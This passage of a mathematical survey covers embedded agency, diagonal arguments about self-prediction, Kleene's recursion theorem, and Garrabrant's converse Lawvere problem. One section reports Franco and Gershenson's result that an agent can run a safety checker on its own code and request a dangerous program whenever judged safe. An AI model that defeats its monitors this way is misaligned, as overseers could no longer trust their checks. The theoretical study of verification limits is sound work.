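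The same method works for any statement about strategies and beliefs that does not use "assumes". "Bob does not play left" becomes "Bob plays right", and "Ann does not believe P" becomes "Ann considers it possible that P is false", where "P is false" is then rewritten in the same way. Each player can therefore assume that the other is rational, that the other believes them to be rational, and so on. The players lose the ability to assume predicates such as D and some statements that a player does not assume something.

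Compactness also guarantees a state in which a player is rational and all these beliefs hold at once. At each level, completeness provides a type that assumes the previous level about the other player, and that type has at least one rational strategy. The levels therefore form a sequence of nonempty closed sets, each inside the one before, and in a compact space such sets share a point.

This argument needs more than completeness for the language. Brandenburger and Keisler also show that, when the strategy sets are finite or countable, some countable structure is complete for the language without negation, but the compactness argument does not apply to that structure. The accounts of iterated admissibility also need ranked lists of probability distributions, which these structures do not include. Even for ordinary probabilistic beliefs, completeness does not guarantee a state in which both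 players are rational and have common belief in their rationality. Game theorists have found a finite game with a complete structure that has no such state.

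## Whether an embedded agent can fully model itself

An embedded agent reasons about a world that contains it, so a complete model of that world would include a model of the agent. Someone who doubts that an agent could have such a model may mean any of three things:

- An agent cannot store a world larger than itself.
- No predictor is right about every agent that can consult it.
- An agent cannot represent its own program.

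The claim about storage comes from a counting argument and holds only for some kinds of model. The claim about predictors comes from a diagonal argument and is true only in a restricted form, and the claim about programs is false.

### What Demski and Garrabrant claim

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent cannot store an accurate, detailed model of its world, because the agent is smaller than the world. A complete model would also have to describe the agent, and that part alone would be as big as the agent itself.

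A counting argument supports a version of this. Suppose Emmy's memory has 10 bits and the rest of her world has 20. The whole world has 2³⁰ possible states but her memory has only 2¹⁰, so it cannot have a different state for each state of the world. This argument does not involve self-reference, but it requires her memory to be finite. An infinite row of memory cells can contain a copy of itself if cell 2n repeats the content of cell n for every n. The odd-numbered cells can then hold anything.

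An agent may need much less memory to store a description of the actual world than to tell all possible worlds apart. A few lines of code can generate a trillion digits of π, and a short description could likewise determine a large world. Demski and Garrabrant accept this later in the paper, where they write that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very approximately. Such an agent has the right model but lacks the computing power to use it fully.

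The argument about prediction applies however large the agent's model is. Suppose you have decided to do the opposite of whatever a predictor tells you that you will do. The predictor must then either be wrong or keep its prediction from you. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

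Demski and Garrabrant assume that an agent can represent its own program. In their five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between $5 and $10 and receives whatever it takes. The agent has its own source code and that of its simple universe, and it searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to. If it finds a proof that taking $5 leads to more money, it takes $5. Otherwise, it takes $10. Given enough time to search, it finds such a proof and takes $5.

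To see why, let Z be the statement "If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0." If there were a proof of Z, the agent would find it and take $5. The first part of Z would then be true because the agent would get $5, and the second part would be vacuously true because the agent would not take $10. The agent can prove all this, so it can prove that a proof of Z would make Z true. By Löb's theorem, a theory that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. The agent therefore finds a proof of Z and takes $5. It can represent its own program, and it makes this mistake because it can reason about that program.

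In these discussions, Demski and Garrabrant draw on the liar paradox, the halting problem and Löb's theorem, but do not mention Lawvere. Few writers on AI safety invoke Lawvere by name to show that an agent cannot model itself. Garrabrant cited the theorem for other purposes in his 2017 open problem. He used it to rule out some variants of the space of agents he was looking for, and explained why it does not rule out the space itself. He also hoped that such a space would link Lawvere's theorem to another family of fixed-point theorems. Nova Spivack does invoke Lawvere to argue for a limit on all self-models, including those of AI systems, in the article *Representational Incompleteness*. Recent papers that claim similar limits tend to start from Gödel, Turing or Kleene.

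### An agent for every policy

The diagonal argument about agents has four premises:

1. There is a set of agents, each of which can meet any of the others or a copy of itself.
2. There are two actions, left and right, and an agent takes exactly one of them at every meeting.
3. For every policy towards agents, some agent in the set has that policy.
4. One such policy is to predict what the other agent would do on meeting a copy of itself, and then do the opposite.

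Suppose there are three agents, P, Q and R, with the following policies.

| Agent | On meeting P | On meeting Q | On meeting R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | **left** | left | left |
| Q | left | **right** | right |
| R | right | left | **right** |

The diagonal shows what each agent does on meeting its own copy. The opposite policy is to go right on meeting P and left on meeting Q or R. None of the three agents has this policy, because P goes left on meeting its own copy, while Q and R each go right on meeting theirs.

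We can add an agent S that goes right on meeting P and left on meeting Q or R. But the policy also covers meetings with S, where it requires S to do the opposite of what S does. So S cannot have the policy, and the four premises contradict each other. This is the proof of Lawvere's theorem applied to agents, with swapping left and right as the fixed-point-free map.

### Probabilities in place of actions

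The contradiction depends on no action being its own opposite. If each agent instead chooses a probability x of going left, the opposite of x is 1 − x, so S can follow its policy on meeting its copy by going left with probability 1/2. A prediction of 1/2 is then correct, although it does not help to guess which way S will go on a particular occasion.

Demski and Garrabrant describe the same solution for rock-paper-scissors. If both players want to win and can predict each other better than chance, they are in a version of the liar paradox. The paradox disappears if each player chooses each move with probability 1/3.

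Predicting probabilities is not enough by itself to block the diagonal argument. S could go left for certain when the predicted probability of left is below 1/2, and right for certain otherwise. This rule is discontinuous, and no prediction is correct for it. Every continuous response to a predicted probability has a fixed point, so the diagonal argument fails if the agents are limited to continuous policies. This removes an objection to a space of agents with every continuous policy, but it does not answer Garrabrant's question, which is whether such a space exists.

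Whether it is reasonable to allow only continuous policies depends on how an agent learns the prediction. If it receives better and better approximations to a probability, it has to act after finitely many of them, when it may not yet know which side of 1/2 the probability is on. If it receives the probability as an exact fraction, it can easily follow a rule that switches actions at 1/2.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) traces a diagonal argument about prediction to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. In a simple version, a program estimates the probability of each next bit of a sequence as an exact fraction. We generate the sequence by running the program at every step and adding the bit it gave the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The program never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, although the sequence is computable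 and another program could predict it perfectly. Combining all the computable predictors gives a predictor that does nearly as well as any of them but is not computable. For the same reason, AIXI is not in its own list of environments.

A predictor can also prevent sharp responses by randomising. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a machine that asks an oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would always output 1. The oracle can be consistent only if it answers by flipping a fair coin, as reflective oracles do. The machine then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2.

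### Agents that never act

If the agents are programs, the premise that they always act may fail. The obvious way for S to predict another agent is to simulate it. When S meets its copy, it simulates S meeting S, and the simulated S starts a simulation of its own. This never ends, so S never acts and the table has a blank on its diagonal. Swapping each action for its opposite leaves a blank unchanged, as in the halting problem.

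We could give S a deadline and have it go left if the simulation has not finished after a million steps. S would then always act, but it would no longer follow the policy in the fourth premise, because when it met its copy, the simulation would not finish in time and S would go left without a prediction.

*Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* extends its argument about time-limited machines to circuits of fixed depth and to register machines with limited resources. It again assumes that simulating a device takes more resources than running it.

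### One contrarian agent is enough

The third premise, that there is an agent for every policy, is about the set of agents as a whole. If it is false, some policy belongs to no agent, but every agent in the set may still be able to model itself. P, for example, always goes left and could easily store that fact. An agent could even store the complete table for P, Q and R and so know what each of them does in every case, although the table would lack five of the eight possible policies towards them.

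The claim that no predictor is right about every agent does not need this premise. Let F be a program that takes the source code of two agents and always predicts whether the first goes left or right when it meets the second. Let C be an agent that, on meeting any agent x, runs F to predict what x does when it meets its own copy, and then does the opposite. C always acts, because F always produces a prediction. When C meets its own copy, it does the opposite of what F predicts for C, so F is wrong. The argument uses only C's row of the table, as in Roberts's version of the theorem.

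The argument provides a contrarian agent C for each predictor F, but other predictors may still predict C correctly. For example, if F always predicts left, then C always goes right, and a program that always predicts right is correct about C.

F must also always return an answer. A program that simulates an agent and reports what it does is never wrong, but it gives no answer about an agent that never acts. If C ran this program on itself, the program would never return an answer and C would never act.

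### A program that has its own source code

Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can use its own source code. As Franco and Gershenson (2026) state it in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, for any program m with two inputs, there is a program m\* such that running m\* on input x gives the same result as running m on inputs m\* and x. So if we can write a program that does something with any source code it is given, there is also a program that does the same thing with its own source code.

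The construction takes four lines:

1. For any program y, let d(y) be the program that, on input x, runs y on the inputs y and x.
2. Let k be the program that, on inputs y and x, runs m on the inputs d(y) and x.
3. Let m\* be d(k).
4. On input x, m\* runs k on the inputs k and x. By line 2, this runs m on the inputs d(k) and x, and d(k) is m\*.

The program m\* does not contain a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. It contains k, and a rule for building the rest. The following English instruction works in a similar way:

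Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out all of it, including the quotation marks. The quoted part is only about half as long as the instruction, but it is used twice, once as the command and once as the text to copy.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, point out that von Neumann's self-reproducing machine has a similar design, with a working part and a tape that describes it. They use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own source code inside a virtual machine. They say this does not show that current language models do the same, and they find no evidence that these models have complete access to themselves. They also note that a model's description of itself need not be a copy of every weight.

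An agent can represent its own program without running out of room. If it is deterministic and keeps a record of its inputs, it can in principle also reconstruct any of its past states. Its future actions are harder to work out. A program that tries to predict what it will do by simulating itself to the end never finishes, because each simulation has to include another. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would know its own action from its source code, but no real agent knows them all.

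The diagonal step in the argument against F also gives a program access to its own code. Line 1 of Kleene's construction runs y on its own code, just as the diagonal of the agents' table pairs each agent with itself.

Franco and Gershenson combine self-description with contrarian behaviour. They consider a checker that takes any agent and always outputs "safe" or "unsafe", where an agent is unsafe if it ever asks to run a program from some dangerous class. Kleene's theorem implies that some agent runs the checker on its own source code, then requests a dangerous program if the answer is "safe" and a harmless one if the answer is "unsafe". The checker is therefore wrong about this agent on every input, although the agent always chooses a next step.

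This proof is sound, but it does not fully support the paper's title. It shows that no checker is right about every agent, which leaves open how many agents a good checker could get right. Franco and Gershenson also find that the question becomes decidable if the agent's context, running time and the values it handles are limited. The bounded problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input. Nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. But a contrarian agent cannot make a slow checker wrong if running the checker would exceed the agent's own limits.

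### Stronger claims about self-models

Spivack claims that every self-model, whether it belongs to an AI, a brain or an organisation, has a permanent blind spot. The claim rests on a theorem that Spivack reports checking with the proof assistant Lean: if a map has no fixed points, applying it to each entry on the diagonal of a table gives a result that is not a row of the table. This is correct, but it is the usual diagonal argument. Spivack calls it strictly more general than Lawvere's theorem because it does not need a cartesian closed category. But Lawvere's paper already covers categories with only finite products, a version that nLab associates with Yanofsky. Spivack also leaves out Lawvere's main hypothesis, that the table has a row for every permitted map.

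Spivack concludes that a system cannot represent its own diagonal. The table for P, Q and R is a counterexample to the plain reading of this claim, since its diagonal is left, right, right, which is also Q's row. The table lacks the opposite of the diagonal, but that row does not describe how P, Q or R behaves. A self-model has a blind spot only if it leaves out something true of the system, and a missing row need not be true of anything. Spivack's claim that complete interpretability of AI systems is impossible has the same gap. A researcher who wants to know what a system does needs a correct description of its behaviour, not a table with every conceivable behaviour as a row.

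*Every Mirror Has a Blind Spot* addresses the question more directly, because its central condition concerns how a system responds to a prediction. It states that a system can predict itself perfectly if and only if its response has a fixed point. With two actions, there are four possible responses: always go left, always go right, do as predicted, or do the opposite. Only the last has no fixed point, so a response chosen at random has a 1/4 chance of lacking one. With n actions the chance is ((n − 1)/n)ⁿ, which is about 0.30 for three actions and approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as n grows.

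The paper also claims that any sufficiently complex system that models itself has an irreducible gap in its self-knowledge. This does not follow, because the figures are averages over randomly chosen responses. Real agents do not choose their responses at random, and an agent that ignores predictions about itself has no contrarian responses. The paper also notes that a fixed point may be hard to find even when one must exist. For continuous responses in general, finding one is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. For a single probability, repeatedly halving the interval that must contain a fixed point quickly gets close to one.

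Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, claims that no finite system, including any AI, can by itself produce the theorem that it has limits. The proof is unsound. Buono argues that a computer can decide whether a statement is derivable because it can list all the derivations. Such a list will eventually confirm that a statement is derivable if it is, but may never show that it isn't. Buono also argues that a system cannot make statements about its own rules because the rules apply only to terms. But Buono gives each rule a Gödel number, which turns facts about the rules into facts about numbers, and a system with enough arithmetic can derive many of these. Standard theories of arithmetic can even prove that if they are consistent, they cannot prove their own Gödel sentences.

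Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that an agent cannot in general compute how far ahead it can predict a chaotic environment. Small errors in measuring the present state of such an environment grow exponentially, but this limits outside observers as much as the agent. Ganguly only sketches the argument about self-knowledge, appealing to the halting problem without showing how knowing how far ahead the agent can predict would settle whether a program halts. Ganguly also assumes that the agent's model of itself is incomplete, although Kleene's theorem shows that an agent can have a complete description of its own program.

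Even a correct proof that exact self-models are impossible might have little practical importance. People plan and improve their habits with rough models of themselves, and they rarely need to model their own self-modeling. An AI could replace a slow subroutine with a faster one without predicting every later thought. A designer who wants a theory of how embedded agents should reason still has to explain why rough models are good enough, and the diagonal argument does not help with that.

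### The limit that survives

The diagonal argument limits predictions about an agent that the agent can learn before it acts. Suppose that a predictor always names one of the available actions, and that the agent learns the prediction and then takes a different action, whatever the prediction was. The prediction is wrong, and unlimited time and memory would not have made it right. If the agents are programs, such an agent exists for every predictor that always answers and that the agents can run. The agent can find the prediction about itself without help, because it can have its own source code and run the predictor on it.

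This applies to an agent's predictions of itself. If Emmy can consult a part of herself that always predicts her next action, and then act against the prediction, that part cannot be infallible. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a rule that would make an agent do this on purpose. Whenever the agent is too sure which action it will take, it takes a different one, so that it sometimes tries actions it would otherwise never learn about.

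Emmy can predict herself correctly when there is at least one prediction she would go along with. If there are several, any of them would come true once she believed it, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that an outside predictor could then control her by choosing which one to tell her. The diagonal argument does not apply to an outsider who tells her nothing. Given her program, her inputs and enough computing power, such an outsider could predict everything she does.

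## Garrabrant's question: can a space of agents contain every continuous policy?

If every agent deterministically takes one of two actions, no set of agents contains every policy towards its own members. In March 2017, Garrabrant asked whether this still holds when agents can randomise and the set need only contain the continuous policies. In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, he credits the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan with asking the same question about three years earlier.

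### From agents to a topological space

Each part of the question comes from a simple picture of agents that observe one another:

- An agent goes left or right and can randomise, so its behaviour in any situation is a number in [0, 1], the probability of going left.
- Its policy is a continuous map from the space of possible observations to [0, 1].
- It observes one other agent and nothing else, so the space of observations is the space X of agents.
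- A map f from X to the function space [0, 1]^X sends each agent to its policy. This map should be continuous, so that a small change in an agent makes only a small change in its policy. Other agents can then respond continuously to an agent's policy by responding continuously to the agent.
- The map should be surjective, so that some agent has each continuous policy.

Garrabrant called the search for such a space the converse Lawvere problem, and a space that solves it is a converse Lawvere space. One can also state the problem without choosing a topology for the function space. In this form, the problem is to find a space X and a continuous table E, with rows and columns indexed by X and entries in [0, 1], such that every continuous map from X to [0, 1] is a row of E. The entry E(x, y) is the probability that agent x goes left on meeting agent y.

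One reader of the post objected to the continuity requirement. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. As the opponent's probability of showing heads falls from just above 1/2 to just below it, that player's best reply jumps from always showing heads to always showing tails. No agent with a continuous policy can play this way, so a converse Lawvere space would lack some agents that a game theorist might want.

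### Why Lawvere's theorem does not decide the question

Lawvere's theorem would rule out a converse Lawvere space if some continuous map from [0, 1] to itself had no fixed point. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map from a closed ball of any finite dimension to itself has a fixed point. The interval [0, 1] is the one-dimensional closed ball, so no such map exists. Topospaces' *Brouwer fixed-point theorem* notes that the one-dimensional case is often derived from the intermediate value theorem. That theorem justifies the earlier argument about a graph crossing the unit square.

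The answer changes to no if we replace the interval with a circle. A quarter-turn of the circle is continuous and moves every point, so by Lawvere's theorem no space X has a continuous surjection onto the continuous maps from X to the circle. Garrabrant offered this as a quick test of proposed solutions. If a construction would also work with a circle in place of [0, 1], it must contain a mistake.

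Lawvere's theorem does not exclude a surjection, but this is only weak evidence that one exists. In *Cantor's theorem for posets*, Trimble studies a similar case with ordered sets and order-preserving maps. Every order-preserving map from {0, 1} to itself, with 0 below 1, has a fixed point. Lawvere's theorem therefore does not rule out an ordered set Y with an order-preserving surjection onto the order-preserving maps from Y to {0, 1}. Trimble proves by other means that no such Y exists.

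### Joining two families of fixed-point theorems

Garrabrant had a second reason for wanting a converse Lawvere space. He divided the fixed-point theorems he met in decision theory into two families. Lawvere's family contains the diagonal arguments behind the theorems of Cantor, Gödel and Löb, and behind programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's code. Brouwer's family contains the intermediate value theorem and Kakutani's theorem, and researchers use it to prove that Nash equilibria and reflective oracles exist.

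A converse Lawvere space would link the families, because Lawvere's proof would then yield the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem. Let g be any continuous map from [0, 1] to itself. Suppose an agent works out the probability v that the other agent goes left when it meets its own copy, and then goes left with probability g(v). This policy is continuous, so some agent p has it. When p meets its own copy, its probability of going left is a fixed point of g. Deriving Brouwer's theorem in n dimensions this way would require a space X with a continuous surjection onto the continuous maps from X to the n-dimensional ball.

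This would not make Brouwer's theorem easier to prove. The one-dimensional case already has a two-line proof, and since rotating a circle can move every point, any proof that X exists has to use some property that distinguishes an interval from a circle. The topology would go into constructing X rather than proving that the fixed point exists, much as the hard part of Gödel's theorem is the coding. Higuchi describes a different link between the two subjects, in which Michael Shulman proves Brouwer's theorem in a type theory with a built-in notion of continuity. Lawvere's theorem does not assume that extra structure.

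### FairBot and the ubiquitous version

In *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (October 2017), Garrabrant asked for a space with a stronger property. A continuous map f from X to Y is ubiquitous if, for every continuous map g from X to Y, there is a point x with f(x) = g(x). When Y is the space of policies, g continuously assigns a policy to each agent, and ubiquity means that at least one agent already has the policy g assigns to it. Every ubiquitous map is surjective, because g can assign the same policy to every agent.

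Garrabrant's question was motivated by a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players can see each other's source code. Let E(x, y) now be the probability that x cooperates with y. Garrabrant defines the payoff to x as 2E(y, x) − E(x, y). Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1, whatever the other player does, but it raises the other player's payoff by 2, so both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect.

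FairBot is an agent that cooperates with every opponent exactly as often as that opponent cooperates with it. An ordinary converse Lawvere space does not obviously contain such an agent. For any agent A, the space contains an agent A′ that treats each opponent B as B treats A, because this policy is continuous. But A′ may differ from A, and B may treat the two differently.

Ubiquity closes this gap:

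1. To each agent B, assign the policy of treating every agent A as A treats B. This policy varies continuously with B.
2. By ubiquity, some agent F already has the policy assigned to it.
3. So F treats every agent A as A treats F, which means that E(F, A) = E(A, F).

If an opponent cooperates with FairBot with probability p, FairBot also cooperates with probability p, and each receives 2p − p = p. The opponent therefore does best to cooperate with probability 1. But when FairBot plays against a copy of itself, the definition only requires its probability of cooperating to equal itself, so it does not guarantee that the two copies cooperate.

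The same method gives an UnfairBot, U, with E(U, A) = 1 − E(A, U) for every agent A. Suppose FairBot cooperates with UnfairBot with probability p, and UnfairBot cooperates with FairBot with probability q. FairBot's policy requires p = q, and UnfairBot's requires q = 1 − p. Both probabilities are therefore 1/2, and each player's expected payoff is 1/2. If the two agents had to cooperate or defect with certainty, no pair of actions would satisfy both policies. Garrabrant points out that FairBot and UnfairBot can coexist because every continuous map from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, which is also why the diagonal argument fails to exclude a converse Lawvere space.

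All this depends on a suitable space existing, and ubiquity is impossible in any metric space (one whose topology comes from a distance). Suppose a sequence of distinct agents y₁, y₂, y₃, … converges to an agent y. Assign to each agent B a policy that cooperates with y₁ with probability 0, with y₂ with probability 1 − E(B, y₁), with y₃ with probability 1 − E(B, y₂), and so on. In a metric space, we can fill in the remaining values so that the policy is continuous and varies continuously with B. An agent that had the policy assigned to it would cooperate with y₁, y₂, y₃, … with probabilities 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Continuity requires these probabilities to converge to its probability of cooperating with y, but they don't converge, so no such agent exists. If the space contains no such sequence, every map from it is continuous, and Cantor's argument applies.

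FairBot may still be possible in a metric space. Garrabrant remarked that a property weaker than ubiquity might be enough to construct it, and that agents with access to a reflective oracle include a true FairBot.

### No homeomorphism

Garrabrant originally asked for a homeomorphism between X and [0, 1]^X, not just a surjection. A homeomorphism is a one-to-one correspondence that is continuous in both directions, so each policy would belong to exactly one agent, and a small change in the policy would mean a small change in the agent. Sam Eisenstat, a researcher at MIRI, showed that such a homeomorphism is impossible.

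Eisenstat's argument follows Lawvere's proof and tracks how the fixed point depends on g, a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself. The altered diagonal varies continuously with g. If the map from agents to policies is a homeomorphism, the agent p whose policy is the altered diagonal also varies continuously with g, and so does the fixed point E(p, p). A homeomorphism would therefore give a continuous rule that picks a fixed point for every continuous map from [0, 1] to itself.

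No such rule exists. Let g add a small number s to its input, then replace any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. The only fixed point of g is 1 if s is positive and 0 if s is negative. As s increases through 0, g changes continuously, but its fixed point jumps from 0 to 1.

The argument uses only a continuous way of choosing an agent for each policy, so it also rules out any surjection that allows such a choice. In a converse Lawvere space, then, any way of choosing an agent for each policy must assign distant agents to some nearly identical policies.

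One participant in the discussion suggested looking in domain theory, which has spaces D that are homeomorphic to the space of continuous maps from D to itself. Such a space would solve the problem if there were continuous maps s from [0, 1] to D and r from D to [0, 1] with r(s(v)) = v for every v. For any policy q, the map that sends x to s(q(x)) would then correspond to some agent in D, and applying r to its output would give back q. However, the standard examples have a least element whose only open neighborhood is the whole space, so every continuous map from such a space to [0, 1] is constant and r cannot exist.

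### What metric spaces leave out

David Simmons, a mathematician who replied to Garrabrant's post, thought that the right condition was uniform continuity rather than ordinary continuity. A function is uniformly continuous if, for each tolerance in the output, the same limit on the change in the input works everywhere. This condition suits agents that have to compute their response to a given precision using an amount of computation that does not depend on what they observe.

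Simmons proved that no metric space X has a uniformly continuous table whose rows include every uniformly continuous policy. The uniform continuity of such a table would put the same limit on how sharply every row can change. If X has pairs of distinct points that are arbitrarily close together, we can choose pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … so close that every row changes by less than 1/2ᵏ between xₖ and yₖ. Simmons constructs a uniformly continuous policy that is 0 at each yₖ and greater than 1/2ᵏ at each xₖ. No row changes that much between these points, so the policy is not in the table. If X has no such pairs, every map from X to [0, 1] is uniformly continuous, and Cantor's argument applies.

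For example, suppose that X is [0, 1] and that the values of any row at two points differ by at most 10 times the distance between the points. The square root function is uniformly continuous on [0, 1], but it is not a row, because between 0 and 1/10,000 it rises by 1/100, which is 100 times the distance.

This proof never has an agent observe itself, except in the case that relies on Cantor's argument. It would also work if the agents that act and the agents they observe came from two separate spaces. In Simmons's practical reading, an agent has limited resources for telling inputs apart, and some policies need finer distinctions than those resources allow.

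He then asked what happens if the table only has to include policies up to a fixed level of sharpness. Some spaces have such a table, but it can require a very large number of bits. Let agents be infinite strings of bits, and consider the policies that choose left or right after reading the first n bits of the other agent. There are 2ⁿ possible beginnings and therefore 2 to the power 2ⁿ such policies, so an agent needs at least 2ⁿ bits of its own to specify one. That many bits are enough, because one bit can record the response to each beginning. For n = 30, this is more than a billion bits. Simmons's estimate is higher, because he treats the number of policies as if it were the number of bits needed to tell them apart.

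This table avoids the contradiction because it excludes the contrarian policy. That policy depends on what an agent does when it meets its own copy, which can depend on any of the agent's first 2ⁿ bits, but a permitted policy can use only n of them.

Simmons extended his proof to policies that are uniformly continuous on each bounded part of X, but not necessarily on all of X. He chooses the kth pair so close together that every agent within distance k of a fixed starting point changes its response by less than 1/2ᵏ. Every agent is within distance k once k is large enough, so the new policy belongs to none of them. Simmons's proof therefore covers all agents, whereas a later summary of it in the same thread sets a limit only for those in one bounded part, which is not enough to cover the rest.

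This extension answers Garrabrant's original question for a large class of spaces, because it implies that no locally compact Polish space is a converse Lawvere space. A Polish space is one whose topology comes from a distance with no missing limits, and in which some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. It is locally compact if every point has a compact neighbourhood, as in the line, the plane and the Cantor space. Simmons showed that one can choose the distance on such a space so that every closed and bounded subset is compact. A continuous map is uniformly continuous on a compact set, so every continuous table then meets the conditions of the extension.

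The result matters for computation because Polish spaces have a good theory of computable points and maps, based on better and better approximations. When a Polish space X is not locally compact, the function space [0, 1]^X has no suitable topology, but we can still ask whether a table exists.

### Manifolds and spaces of strings

Another participant proposed the real line with the natural numbers removed as a solution, then found an error in the argument. In January 2019, the same person proved that no manifold is a solution, and neither is any countable union of manifolds inside a metric space. A manifold is a space that looks like Euclidean space near each point. The result rules out the proposed space, which is a manifold, and also the rational numbers, which are a countable union of points, because a single point is a manifold of dimension 0.

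The proof compares sizes in a topological sense. It requires that X be a countable union of compact subsets and that every point in the closure of a subset of X be the limit of a sequence in that subset.

1. Choose a sequence of distinct agents that converges to another agent, and consider only how policies respond to these agents. Call this part of a policy its trace.
2. The agents in each compact piece of X have a compact set of traces, because a continuous image of a compact set is compact.
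3. A compact set of traces contains no open set. Near any trace, there are others that switch between two slightly different values later and later in the sequence, and no selection of these converges.
4. The traces form a complete metric space. By Baire's theorem, countably many closed sets that contain no open set cannot fill such a space, so no agent has some of the traces.
5. Each missing trace extends to a continuous policy on the whole of X, and no agent has that policy.

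Locally compact Polish spaces have both properties, so this proof also gives Simmons's result about them. Neither proof covers the space of infinite sequences of natural numbers, which is not a countable union of compact pieces. This space is a natural way to represent agents as infinite strings of symbols, with two strings close if they start with the same long run of symbols.

A diagonal argument excludes these strings after all. In such a space, for any two disjoint closed sets, some continuous map takes only the values 0 and 1 and is 1 on one set and 0 on the other. Let d(x) be the probability that agent x goes left on meeting its own copy. The sets where d(x) is at most 1/3 and where d(x) is at least 2/3 are closed and disjoint, so there is a continuous policy h, with only the values 0 and 1, that is 1 on the first set and 0 on the second. Where h is 1, d is below 2/3, and where h is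 0, d is above 1/3, so h and d differ at every agent. If an agent p had the policy h, then h(p) would equal d(p), so no agent has this policy.

A continuous policy on [0, 1] could not change from 1 to 0 in this way without passing through the values in between, but one on a space of strings can. The space of agents must therefore be connected in some way, as the interval of probabilities is, so that a contrarian policy cannot skip the fixed point.

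### McCallum's claimed proof

McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, claims to prove that no converse Lawvere space exists. Rupert McCallum had earlier claimed that one does exist. He proposed a space of uncountably long strings of 0s and 1s and submitted the solution to *Geometry and Topology*, but withdrew the claim after Alex Mennen, who had taken part in Garrabrant's early discussions of the problem, pointed out an error.

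The 2020 argument relies on Lawvere's proof being constructive, in that it builds a fixed point of g from g and the surjection. McCallum supposes that a surjection exists and moves to a small model of set theory that contains a version of it. He then chooses a collection of sets of natural numbers that contains a code for everything in this model and for anything computable from its members. The collection must also be too small to satisfy weak König's lemma, the principle that every infinite tree with at most two branches at each step has an infinite path. Following a proof in Stephen Simpson's *Subsystems of Second Order Arithmetic*, McCallum looks for a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself that is in the collection but has no fixed point there. Such a map would contradict Lawvere's construction.

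But no such map exists in one dimension. Let g be a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself with a code in the collection. If g has a rational fixed point, the collection contains it. If not, we can compute a fixed point from g by repeatedly halving the interval and keeping a half that has one. Each midpoint m is rational, so g(m) differs from m, and a good enough approximation of g(m) shows which is larger and hence which half to keep. Since this computes a fixed point from g, the collection contains one.

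In higher dimensions, the fixed points that Brouwer's theorem guarantees can't always be computed. Taylor, in *constructive Brouwer fixed point theorem*, mentions a two-dimensional counterexample by Günter Baigger. So if the rest of McCallum's argument is sound, it might show something about maps to a disc, but Garrabrant asked about maps to an interval.

### Two topologies on the same agents

McCallum also offers a weaker positive result, in which the space of agents has two topologies. The agents are strings of 0s and 1s whose length is the first uncountable ordinal. Agents are close in the space A′ if they share a given countable initial segment, and close in A″ if they agree at finitely many given positions, so A′ has the finer topology. McCallum claims that for every X in a class that includes all closed balls, there is a continuous surjection from A′ onto the continuous maps from A″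 to X.

With two topologies, a surjection is easy to find. For example, suppose the agents are the points of [0, 1], and the acting agents have the topology in which every set is open. Every map from this space is continuous, and there are as many continuous policies on the ordinary [0, 1] as there are points, so any one-to-one matching of points with policies is a continuous surjection. The diagonal is usually not continuous in the ordinary topology, so the altered diagonal is not a permitted policy and Lawvere's proof fails.

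McCallum therefore adds a condition that implies the diagonal is continuous on A″ as well. Lawvere's proof then works, and Brouwer's theorem would follow. But no surjection can meet the condition when X is [0, 1]. A″ is a space of strings in which continuous maps to {0, 1} can separate closed sets, so the policy h from the previous argument is continuous on A″ and differs from the diagonal at every agent.

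The mistake also shows up in Garrabrant's test with the circle. McCallum requires X to be contractible, meaning that one can shrink it continuously to a point within itself. A circle meets all the other requirements but is not contractible, and McCallum writes that the proof makes no essential use of contractibility. The same proof would then show that every continuous map from the circle to itself has a fixed point, but a quarter-turn has none.

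McCallum hoped that smaller versions of the construction might be relevant to AI. When he announced the preprint in *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*, he described a space of agents for all policies computable in polynomial time. Mennen replied that this example would need strings as long as those for computable policies in general, and McCallum agreed that this might make it less interesting.

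In the October 2026 edition of his survey, Higuchi still cites version 2 of the preprint and describes its conditions without reproducing the proofs. Because the published argument does not work for the interval, Garrabrant's question remains open for spaces outside the classes that Simmons and others have excluded.

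## Eisenstat's answer with reflective oracles

Sam Eisenstat had ruled out a homeomorphism between agents and policies. In *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017), he gave a positive answer to a modified version of Garrabrant's question. His agents are programs instead of points in a topological space. The permitted policies are those a program can carry out with the help of a reflective oracle, and a single table has all of them as rows.

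### What a reflective oracle is

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, introduced these oracles so that an agent could reason about a world containing other agents like itself. Their programs can flip a coin with any rational bias and can put questions to an oracle O. Each question names a program M and a rational number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself consult O. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it may choose its answer at random, independently each time. It is reflective if it meets two conditions for every M and p:

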